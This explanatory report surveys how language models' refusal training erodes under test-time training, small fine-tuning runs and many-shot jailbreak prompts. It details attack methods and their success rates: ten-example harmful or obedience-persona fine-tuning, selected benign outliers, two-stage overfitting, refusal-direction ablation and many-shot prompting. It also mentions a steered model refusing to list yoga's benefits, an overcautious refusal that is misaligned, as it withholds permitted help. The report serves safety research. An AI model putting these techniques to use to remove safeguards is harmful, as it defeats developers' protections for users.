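# Erosion of safety training through inference-time weight updates

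## Models that change their weights while in use, and the safety training they start with

An inference-time weight update is a change to a language model's parameters that happens while the model is serving requests and depends on what those requests contain. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine which piece of text the model is likely to produce next. In most chat products, the developer freezes the weights before testing and releasing the model, and nothing a user types alters them. Several kinds of research systems now train briefly on the user's question, on a document or on the model's own attempts at an answer, and then reply with the altered weights. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counted 87 papers in this area and placed such methods on a "continuum of update timescales" between frozen models and conventional training.

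Updating a model's weights while it is in use could let it learn new information and stop repeating mistakes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose training ended in January. It doesn't know about a software library released in March, and it repeats the same mistake however often a user corrects it. The essay also explains why updates create a safety problem. They change the same weights that store the model's refusals, and nothing separates those refusals from the rest of the model.

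That argument rests on how neural networks work in general, and it doesn't predict how quickly refusal will erode. Experiments are needed to show whether refusal survives one training step, ten, or a month of them. Refusal also has to stay selective. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a model that updates on a mixed stream of prompts will keep refusing the harmful ones and completing the ordinary ones.

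### What safety training does

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's policy. It normally comes at the end of a longer training process, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides into three stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in books, websites and academic papers. A pre-trained model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation.

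Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects pairs of an instruction x and a good answer y, and adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(y | x, θ),

which is small when the model gives the collected answers a high probability. For safety, some of the instructions are harmful requests and their answers are refusals or safe redirections. The experiments in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used a small version of this recipe: 9,000 ordinary instructions with 1,000 harmful ones mixed in, each of the harmful ones paired with a safe response.

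The last stage trains the model on comparisons between responses. When the request is harmful, the preferred response is the refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two responses they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each update can change the model. Direct preference optimisation drops the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

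A model learns refusal late in training, after it has already absorbed a great deal of text, including dangerous material. If its weights are then frozen, no later training can weaken that refusal. An inference-time update is in effect one more training stage, on data that the developer did not choose. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* provides direct evidence that later training can weaken refusal. After safety training, models were trained on 10,000 further instructions, all benign, and their refusals weakened, which happened fastest when the safe answers had been one fixed refusal phrase. Most inference-time updates involve far less training than this, so the result does not show how little would have the same effect.

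### The update and who controls it

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write an update as

θ' = T(θ, D; λ).

The model answers with the updated weights θ' instead of θ. The provider controls some of the quantities these symbols represent, while users and even third parties can control others.

- θ is the set of weights before the update, safety training included. The provider supplies it.
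- T is the procedure that turns old weights into new ones, typically one or a few gradient steps, each of which nudges the weights in the direction that lowers some loss. The provider picks the procedure and the loss.
- D is the data. The user controls it through the prompt and, where the service allows, through examples attached to the request. If the service also trains on retrieved documents, whoever wrote those documents controls part of D without ever touching the service.
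- λ stands for settings such as the number of steps and their size. On a chat service these belong to the provider. On a fine-tuning service the customer often sets them.

In ordinary jailbreaking, an attacker looks for wording that gets past a model's refusals but cannot change the model's weights θ. When D is used to compute updated weights θ', the same wording can affect the answer both as text the model reads and as training data. Experiments differ in how much the attacker controls beyond D, which affects how far their results apply to a real service. Researchers who run a model on their own machines choose λ themselves and may pick a value that helps the attack, while a chat user would have to accept whatever value the provider had set for other purposes.

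T need not change every weight. Many systems in this field use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the large model and attach a different adapter for each user, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is attached, however, freezing W does not protect the safety training, because the model's output depends on W + BA, and a small BA can be enough to change it.

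### The main families

In test-time training (TTT), a model takes a few gradient steps on data tied to the current request before answering it, and usually returns to its old weights afterwards. In the self-supervised form, the model trains only on the user's prompt, by predicting its tokens. In the few-shot form, it trains on a handful of example questions and answers that come with the request. Antonelli and colleagues found that both forms can weaken refusal, and that the few-shot form weakens it far more.

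Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on questions that have no answer key. The method in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the samples that agree with it. Users provide only the questions, and the rest of the training signal comes from the model's existing tendencies, so how it already responds to harmful requests matters a good deal.

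In a third family, the updating is part of the architecture. Slow weights stay fixed after training, while fast weights change as the model processes text. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google Research, describes one such design, Titans. Its memory module is a small neural network that updates its own parameters as text comes in, with larger changes for more surprising input. These updates happen while the model processes the prompt, so there is no separate training phase before the answer.

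Other systems turn a text into an adapter. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a framework in which a model rewrites a passage as a list of statements that follow from it. A LoRA update then trains the model on that list, and the model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it again. Some designs replace the gradient steps with a second network that reads the text and outputs the adapter's weights.

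Users can easily mistake stored text memory for learning. When an assistant recalls someone's name from last week, software has usually saved a note and put it back into the prompt. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. Such notes can change behaviour, for better or worse, but they don't change the weights, and deleting a note removes its effect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody yet knows how to remove reliably. A provider that has kept the earlier weights can restore them, but the model then loses everything it has learned since.

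### How long an update lasts

The shortest-lived updates last for one request. The system computes θ', generates the answer and resets to θ. An attacker who exploits this gets a harmful answer to their own question, but the changed weights don't carry over to the next user. The risk then resembles that of an ordinary jailbreak, unless D includes text from a third party. In that case, an innocent user may get an answer from weights that the third party helped to set.

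An update can also last for one user's session. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied a service that starts each conversation with an empty adapter φ and updates it after every query q,

φₜ = U(φₜ₋₁, qₜ),

until the session ends and the service throws the adapter away. Earlier messages now shape the weights that answer later ones, so an attacker can work gradually. Across four open-weight models, switching the updates on raised the success rate of a final harmful request by 13.00 percentage points on average when the model gave its single most likely answer, and by 22.25 points when the attacker had ten tries. The comparison sessions received identical queries with the updates off. Other users were never at risk, since nobody else's messages passed through that adapter.

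An update is persistent if the service keeps it for later sessions or for other people. If the service keeps it for a single account, a malicious document can affect conversations weeks later, when the user has forgotten opening it. If the service updates weights that everyone shares, the document can affect all users, including those who never sent anything unusual and have no way of knowing what others sent.

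Shared updates have an advantage over brief ones because each user's text is a small part of the data, and the provider can test the new weights before release. A brief update produces weights θ' that exist for a few seconds and are used to answer one question, so nobody can run a safety evaluation on them. Safety tests of the frozen model cover only θ and provide little evidence about θ', which produces the reply.

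How a model's weights are updated and how long the update lasts are separate choices. An operator may discard a LoRA adapter after one answer or use it to serve customers for months. Test-time training (TTT) usually resets the weights, but Khattar and colleagues let updates from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) accumulate over hundreds of steps on a mix of mathematics and jailbreak prompts. They then tested the updated model on harmful requests it had not trained on.

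### Attack success rate

Most of the experiments report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge, normally another language model, rates as harmful compliance. Many also report ASR@10, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten sampled responses is harmful. Language models generate text partly at random, so ASR@10 is closer to the success rate of an attacker who repeats each request.

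Antonelli and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 50 harmful requests, for a total of 500. Each harmful response adds 0.2 points to the ASR, and each request with at least one harmful response adds 2 points to ASR@10. If the judge marks ten responses as harmful, the ASR is 2%, but ASR@10 is 2% if all ten answer the same request and 20% if they answer ten different ones. A large gap between the two figures therefore means that failures are rare on any single try and spread over many requests.

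With samples of this size, small differences in ASR@10 are weak evidence. Under self-supervised TTT, for instance, the figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 4% to 8% after ten steps, an increase of two requests out of fifty. The judge's mistakes also affect both measures. For example, a judge can misclassify nonsense from a model damaged by an update as compliance.

### Deployment in late 2026

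General-purpose chat assistants do not update their weights from conversations as they happen. They carry over only stored text from one conversation to the next. In a January 2026 essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale in frontier models was some way off. In October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as largely static.

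Titans, SEAL and TTRL are research systems, and so is the method that the Google post introduces. The paper behind that method, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), proposes a periodic phase that moves knowledge from the model's context into its long-term parameters. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can run methods of this kind, and the code for TTRL and SEAL is public. Antonelli and colleagues found no commercial interface dedicated to test-time training.

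Fine-tuning services come close to changing a model's weights while it is in use. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, lets customers train LoRA adapters on hosted models and choose the learning rate, rank and number of steps. Researchers have used it to train a model on a problem while solving it, which amounts to test-time training (TTT) where the customer controls both D and λ. Transformer reports that Google's Vertex AI platform offers LoRA tuning of Gemini models. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

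The clearest production case of users' behaviour changing shared weights is Cursor, a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns signs of satisfaction or annoyance into rewards, updates all the weights, and can release a new version every five hours. It had earlier done the same with its autocomplete model, Tab, and said that releasing a version and gathering data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. This process is slower than TTT and works in batches, so no user's message alters the reply to that same message. Before each Composer release, Cursor runs evaluations to catch regressions. The post names one, CursorBench, and mentions no test of whether the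 model still refuses the requests it should.

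## How small fine-tuning runs remove refusal

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a chosen dataset, usually to adapt it to one customer's task. It differs from an inference-time weight update mainly in timing, since the training ends before anyone uses the new model. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how fine-tuning affects refusal.

### Ten examples and five steps

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models with extensive safety training on small datasets. One was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could train only by uploading data to the company's fine-tuning service. The other was Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer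 from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, a strict form of the attack success rate (ASR), was the share of answers that scored 5.

Some runs used 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Others used 10 hand-written conversations with no toxic content. In these, the model took on a new identity whose first duty was obedience, then carried out ordinary instructions. The rest used public datasets that developers use to train models to be more helpful: Alpaca, Dolly and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, which combines text with images.

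| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (benign) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

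The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. For the identity data, the table gives the highest rate among runs of different lengths. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 7.3% after three passes over the ten conversations and 87.3% after ten passes.

The run on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents at OpenAI's prices, and on Llama it took five gradient steps. As far as the researchers could tell, none of their attacks triggered OpenAI's screening of training data. In the identity experiment, the test requests had the same framing as the training conversations. The original models refused under that framing, so the training did cause the change, but the figures are weaker evidence of how the fine-tuned models respond to plainly worded requests.

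Fine-tuning on benign data weakened refusal less and took far more training. One pass through Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples takes about 400 steps at the batch size Meta recommended. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal further, but extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. With every benign dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

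### Harmless data chosen to do harm

Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might search for the harmless data that weakens refusal most. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) carried out such a search in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how strongly each would change the model's weights, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 outliers. On the same 330 requests, the average harmfulness score rose from 1.18 to 3.47 with the Alpaca outliers and to 3.71 with the Dolly outliers. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 3.55. With 100 randomly chosen examples from the same two datasets, the scores were 1.13 and 1.21, close to the model's original score.

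Over 90% of the examples in the researchers' first selection had extremely short answers. Training on them made the model comply in a word or two, which was harmful by the judge's standard but of little practical use. A second selection corrected for length and produced fuller answers. The outliers they found with the 7-billion-parameter Llama also weakened refusal in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Even when outliers made up 1% of a 2,000-example dataset, harmfulness rose well above the level that randomly chosen examples produced. Tools that screen for toxic text gave these harmless examples low scores.

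Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, removed refusal using only ten harmless questions. They first overfitted the model by training it until it refused everything, then trained it on ordinary answers to the same questions. Across ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the average attack success rate was 94.84%, against 97.25% for training on openly harmful data. On Llama-2-7B, the rate was 92.57% with both stages but 4.42% when the model was trained only on the ordinary answers.

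Together, these experiments rule out the simplest explanation, that a model stops refusing because it was trained on examples of harmful compliance. Researchers have proposed several others.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. The base version of the model has had no safety training, but forcing its answers to start with a refusal cut its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%, depending on the refusal used. Base models learn from their training text that a refusal is seldom followed by help, so safety training can succeed by teaching the opening alone.

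When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. Normal training gives a model little practice at recovering from such a start. People who write example answers don't begin to help and then refuse halfway through, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that reinforcement learning would penalise.

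If refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, that would explain why so little fine-tuning is enough to remove it. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at those tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

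Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, put the idea into a form that they could test. A harmful answer can follow a refusal or some other opening, so

P(harm) = P(harm | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harm | no refusal) × P(no refusal).

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets and measured the parts separately, forcing the opening where necessary.

| Training data | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful after another opening |
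|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
| Identity-changing | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% |
| Refuse first, then answer | 85.7% | 65.0% | 87.3% |
| Openly harmful | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% |

When the original model failed to refuse, its response was harmful in 87% of cases. Fine-tuning on identity-changing data made refusals rare without changing that figure, as the first-tokens account predicts.

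A hypothetical example shows how a modest change to the opening can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. Suppose a model has a 0.98 probability of opening with a refusal, which is odds of 49 to 1. Training acts more directly on the logarithm of the odds, here ln 49 ≈ 3.89, than on the probability. An update that lowers the log-odds by 5 leaves −1.11, which is odds of about 0.33 to 1, or a probability of 0.25. The first unit of that shift lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.95, while the fourth lowers it from 0.71 to 0.47. With Kazdan and colleagues' figures for what follows each opening, the chance of a harmful answer would rise from about 5% to about 66%.

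A shift of 5 is realistic, since in the table above the identity data lowered the log-odds of an opening refusal by about 3.8 and the openly harmful data by about 5.5. The curve also means a test can miss early damage, since a model may lose a fifth of its margin and still refuse 95% of the time.

The other two rows of the table suggest that the account is incomplete. In the "refuse first, then answer" data, the model declines harmless requests on safety grounds and then fulfils them. Training on this data hardly changed how often the model opened with a refusal, but it raised the chance of harmful content after a refusal from 3.7% to 65%. With 1,000 such examples, the ASR rose from 8.6% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% on Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI paid the researchers a bounty for the report. By then, OpenAI's service had blocked their openly harmful dataset, and the identity data no longer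 worked on GPT-4o. Where a service accepts openly harmful data, training on it changes the later part of the answer as well as the opening.

Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the model's first five output tokens during fine-tuning, which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after training on 100 harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. Xie and colleagues' overfitting attack still reached an ASR of 92.11% against the same protection. Fine-tuning can therefore break refusal in other ways, though changing the first tokens is the easiest.

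Safety training does not have to depend so heavily on the first tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different ordering of the training examples suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, with much of the gain between the 20th and 100th tokens. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs that an answer is harmful become clearer as the answer goes on, provided that researchers insert a marker for the start of the assistant's turn and read the signs there. A model partway through a harmful answer therefore seems to carry information that the answer is harmful, but ordinary safety training has not taught it to stop.

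### One direction in the activations

A second line of work examines a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces, one list per token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They call the resulting vector r the refusal direction.

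To remove it, they took out the part of every activation x that lies along r:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx),

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They did this in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and without the direction they refused far fewer and produced unsafe text. Adding r had the opposite effect. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous.

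The refusal direction can also be removed permanently by editing the weights, and the change to each weight matrix has rank one. Even a rank-one LoRA adapter can therefore represent an edit that disables refusal. This doesn't show that fine-tuning finds that edit, because Arditi and colleagues removed the direction by hand. Showing that training removes it would require tracking the direction across training steps as refusal declines.

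Removal was also less complete in some models than in others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed had an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.9% with no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. Qwen 7B's ASR was 75% to 79% with or without its system prompt.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a task is beyond the model, and found a distinct direction for each. Steering a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from the one for refusing, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the recognition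 of harm in place. If fine-tuning does the same, a model could stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them as harmful, much as the first-tokens experiments suggest.

### Forgetting and compliance

Neural networks that learn one task and then another often get worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety training as the first task and a customer's data as the second. Methods designed to prevent forgetting, such as replaying some of the old examples, led to a lower attack success rate than ordinary fine-tuning in three model families. This supports the idea that forgetting causes the loss of refusal but doesn't prove it, because fresh refusal examples might help whatever the cause. The researchers also distinguish harmful data from benign data, because harmful examples directly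 contradict what the model learned in safety training, in addition to any forgetting they cause.

If fine-tuning removes refusal by making a model forget its safety training, the model should move back towards its pre-trained state. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* by fine-tuning two models on sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with moderate-gradient examples. The largest-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closest to those of the pre-trained version and furthest from those of the safety-trained version. The ordering was the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

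The evidence on direction is much weaker. In the last layer, large gradients pointed back towards the pre-trained weights only slightly more than medium-sized ones did (a similarity of 0.104 against 0.102 in one part of Llama), and in the middle layers there was no difference. The large-gradient examples were also mostly tasks with short answers, like many of the outliers that Guan and colleagues found. Short answers consist almost entirely of first tokens, so the apparent forgetting may partly be damage to the opening of the answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

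Overfitting can make a model more sensitive to later updates, an effect that forgetting alone does not explain. Xie and colleagues found that after the first stage of their attack, small changes to the weights produced large changes in the model's behaviour, and that harmless and harmful examples pushed the weights in similar directions. Without the overfitting, ten harmless examples hardly change the model because they match what it already does. A model's recent training can therefore affect how much damage the next update does. It is less settled where that damage occurs. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* that refusal can fail through drift in either the weights or the activations, and that protecting only one leaves the model vulnerable to drift in the other.

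Fine-tuning might also make a model more willing to follow instructions. The identity-changing data was designed around that idea, and in every conversation the model either declared its obedience or obeyed an instruction. Xie and colleagues tested the idea by shuffling the ten conversations, which left their content unchanged but cut the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 78% to as little as 8%. In the original order, the first five answers were nearly identical, and replacing them with more varied declarations of obedience also weakened the attack sharply. Repetition early in the training seems to have mattered more than what the answers said.

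General compliance does not explain the other results well either. Guan and colleagues' 100 random examples all showed a model doing what a user asked, yet training on them did not change the harmfulness score. General compliance may still contribute over longer runs on benign data. The average attack success rate across ten models was 32.23% with shuffled identity data and 38.68% in a control run on Alpaca, which contains no declarations of obedience.

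### Refusal circuits

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed account of where refusal is located in a model. It reports finding refusal circuits in the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, before any safety training. These circuits are small sets of neurons that can produce refusals even when the other neurons in the same layers are switched off. Each made up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

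The base models refused 16% to 48% of the harmful requests in one test set. The circuits alone refused all of them, and the models without their circuits refused none. On another set, removing the circuit raised the attack success rate from 33–48% to 88–91%, while removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The clean split is partly a result of the search procedure, which rewarded circuits that refused and models that complied once the circuit was removed, although the test requests came from a different dataset than the one used in the search. Refusing every harmful request also doesn't show that a circuit can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

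On this evidence, safety training strengthens a tendency to refuse that the model already has from pre-training. This is consistent with the finding that a base model will keep refusing once its answer begins with a refusal. Under the forgetting account, a model that drifts back towards its pre-trained state would therefore keep a weak tendency to refuse rather than lose it entirely.

Refusal circuits are hard to identify consistently. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on the same model, the circuits they found overlapped by only 26%. The circuit also changed gradually during safety training, with the overlap between successive checkpoints falling from 98% to 78%. Anyone hoping to protect refusal by freezing the neurons responsible would first have to decide which set to freeze. Yu and colleagues tracked the circuits while refusal was growing stronger, so their results don't show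 whether later fine-tuning dismantles the same neurons, bypasses them or weakens the signals that reach them.

The proposed causes are compatible with one another. The first-tokens account has the best experimental support for short runs on harmful or identity-changing data, while forgetting better explains the loss of refusal in long runs on benign data. The findings on the refusal direction and circuits show that a small part of a model can control refusal, which makes rapid loss plausible whatever the cause.

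### From fine-tuning to inference-time updates

The harmful-data experiments used about as many gradient steps as test-time training (TTT) does. Two steps took Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 22.4%, and a model that trains on each request may well take more than two. But each step in the experiments averaged the gradients from dozens of openly harmful question-answer pairs, and one user's prompt gives a noisier and usually much milder signal.

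Ten examples fit easily into a request, so an attacker can supply enough data to any service that trains on users' examples. Ten harmless examples had almost no effect on a model that had not been overfitted first, which is more reassuring for ordinary users. Harmless data did its damage over hundreds of steps. A service that keeps its updates would eventually run that many steps, but one that resets after each answer never would.

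An attacker's task is easier in one respect at inference time. The fine-tuning studies counted an attack as successful only if the model complied with harmful requests outside its training data. Someone attacking a per-request update needs an answer to only one question, which they know in advance and can build the training text around.

The two settings also differ in who writes the answers the model learns from. A fine-tuning customer uploads both questions and answers, and the provider has time to screen them. In self-supervised TTT, the prompt may contain no answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) can reinforce harmful compliance only where the model already complies some of the time. With either method, the provider has only the moments before the reply to screen the text, and the outlier experiments show that a filter for harmful content would miss some of the most damaging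 text.

Resetting the weights removes the largest danger of fine-tuning, which is that the weakened model stays in service. A service that keeps its updates cannot count on later, ordinary traffic to repair the damage. After training Llama-2-7B-Chat on their 100 outliers, Guan and colleagues trained it again on 2,000 ordinary examples from either Dolly or a set of clinical questions. Much of the harmfulness remained, and it faded fastest when the new data was unlike the old and the steps were large.

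## How many examples in a prompt weaken refusal without changing weights

Examples in a prompt can make a model stop refusing harmful requests while that prompt is in context, even if the model's weights are frozen. This happens through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. For instance, given several English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will translate the next word. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability against safety training by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. A system that trains on its prompt usually also has that prompt in context, so in-context learning alone may cause some of its loss of refusals.

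### A power law for harmful examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how the attack becomes more effective as the number of examples grows. They used a model without safety training to write harmful questions and compliant answers, presented these as an earlier conversation, and put the real request at the end. The attack became practical during 2023, when the longest prompts models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. It also required access through a developer interface, because consumer chat products did not let users insert an invented history.

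The tests covered requests for harmful help, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and ordinary questions that a jailbroken model would answer with insults. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers to the requests for help was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for all five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

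The examples did not have to match the subject of the final request. Requests about deception succeeded after examples of various other harms, but failed when every example concerned discrimination. The model seems to learn to comply with harmful requests in general when the examples are varied, but only on a single subject when they are narrow.

Anil and colleagues tracked the attack with the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives that answer. It falls as the answer becomes more likely, and it registers changes even when the attack almost never succeeds. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

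average of −log P = C·n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly further examples help, and K sets the floor. The formula also fitted in-context tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions, which suggests that the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer could not easily remove the weakness without also damaging the model's useful ability to learn from examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α and so needed fewer examples.

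Further safety training mostly raised C and left α unchanged. The models became less likely to give a harmful answer to a request without examples, but adding examples still reduced that answer's negative log-likelihood at the same proportional rate.

Suppose α = 0.3, K = 0, and training doubles C. To offset this, an attacker must increase the number of examples from n to n′, where 2C·n′^(−0.3) = C·n^(−0.3). This gives n′/n = 2^(1/0.3), or about 10, so an attack that took 25 examples would now take about 250. The table applies the same formula to a one-word answer, with C rising from 4 to 8.

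| Examples in the prompt | Chance of the harmful answer, C = 4 | Chance of the harmful answer, C = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 13% | 2% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 37% |

In a safety test made of short prompts, this training would lower the chance of a harmful answer from 2% to 0.03%. With 1,000 examples in the prompt, it would lower the chance only from 60% to 37%. The training also protects less when α is larger. At α = 0.6, an attacker can offset a doubling of C by using only about three times as many examples.

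### Training on the attack itself

Anil and colleagues also trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, then tested them on prompts with up to 30. C rose again and α hardly changed with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result from the 2024 study, which Panickssery had also worked on. They reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks ending in a refusal or a polite answer. On the insult data, fine-tuning flattened the slope of the fitted line from −0.013 to 0.001. With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model was highly susceptible, while the fine-tuned one almost never gave an inappropriate response. The fine-tuned model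 also refused fewer harmless requests.

The difference may come from the length of the training prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of 8 to 65 examples and tested on no more than 48, so they never tested the model on a longer attack than it had seen in training. Anil and colleagues tested at three times the length of their longest training prompt. A flat slope within the trained range is useful for a model with a short context window, such as Llama with the 8,192 tokens it had in this study, but it doesn't show that the slope stays flat at 500 examples. On one set of harmful questions, a downward slope remained after training, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work again at roughly 256 examples.

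### Harmless examples in the same prompt

Real conversations contain mostly ordinary requests, and an assistant complies with nearly all of them. If a model learned from its prompt only that "the assistant complies", a long, harmless conversation would gradually weaken refusal. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested whether this happens by mixing helpful answers to harmless requests with helpful answers to harmful ones. They put up to 128 examples in the prompt and tested 1,404 final harmful requests, each with two random draws of examples.

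None of the four models treated the two kinds of example as interchangeable. Dai and Patel fitted the odds of compliance to the number of harmful examples, N_h, and of harmless ones, N_b:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1).

A negative β₂ means that adding harmless examples makes a model more likely to refuse. β₂ was −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B and −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. At those values, adding 31 harmless examples to a fixed set of harmful ones roughly halves the odds of compliance. β₂ was indistinguishable from zero for OLMo-3.1-32B. It was slightly positive for GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.03, but that model rarely complied whatever the mix of examples.

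OLMo's developers also publish versions from earlier in its training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage responsible. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples in the prompt made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but this effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation. This training on comparisons between responses apparently taught the model to separate general helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests, though the evidence comes from one model family.

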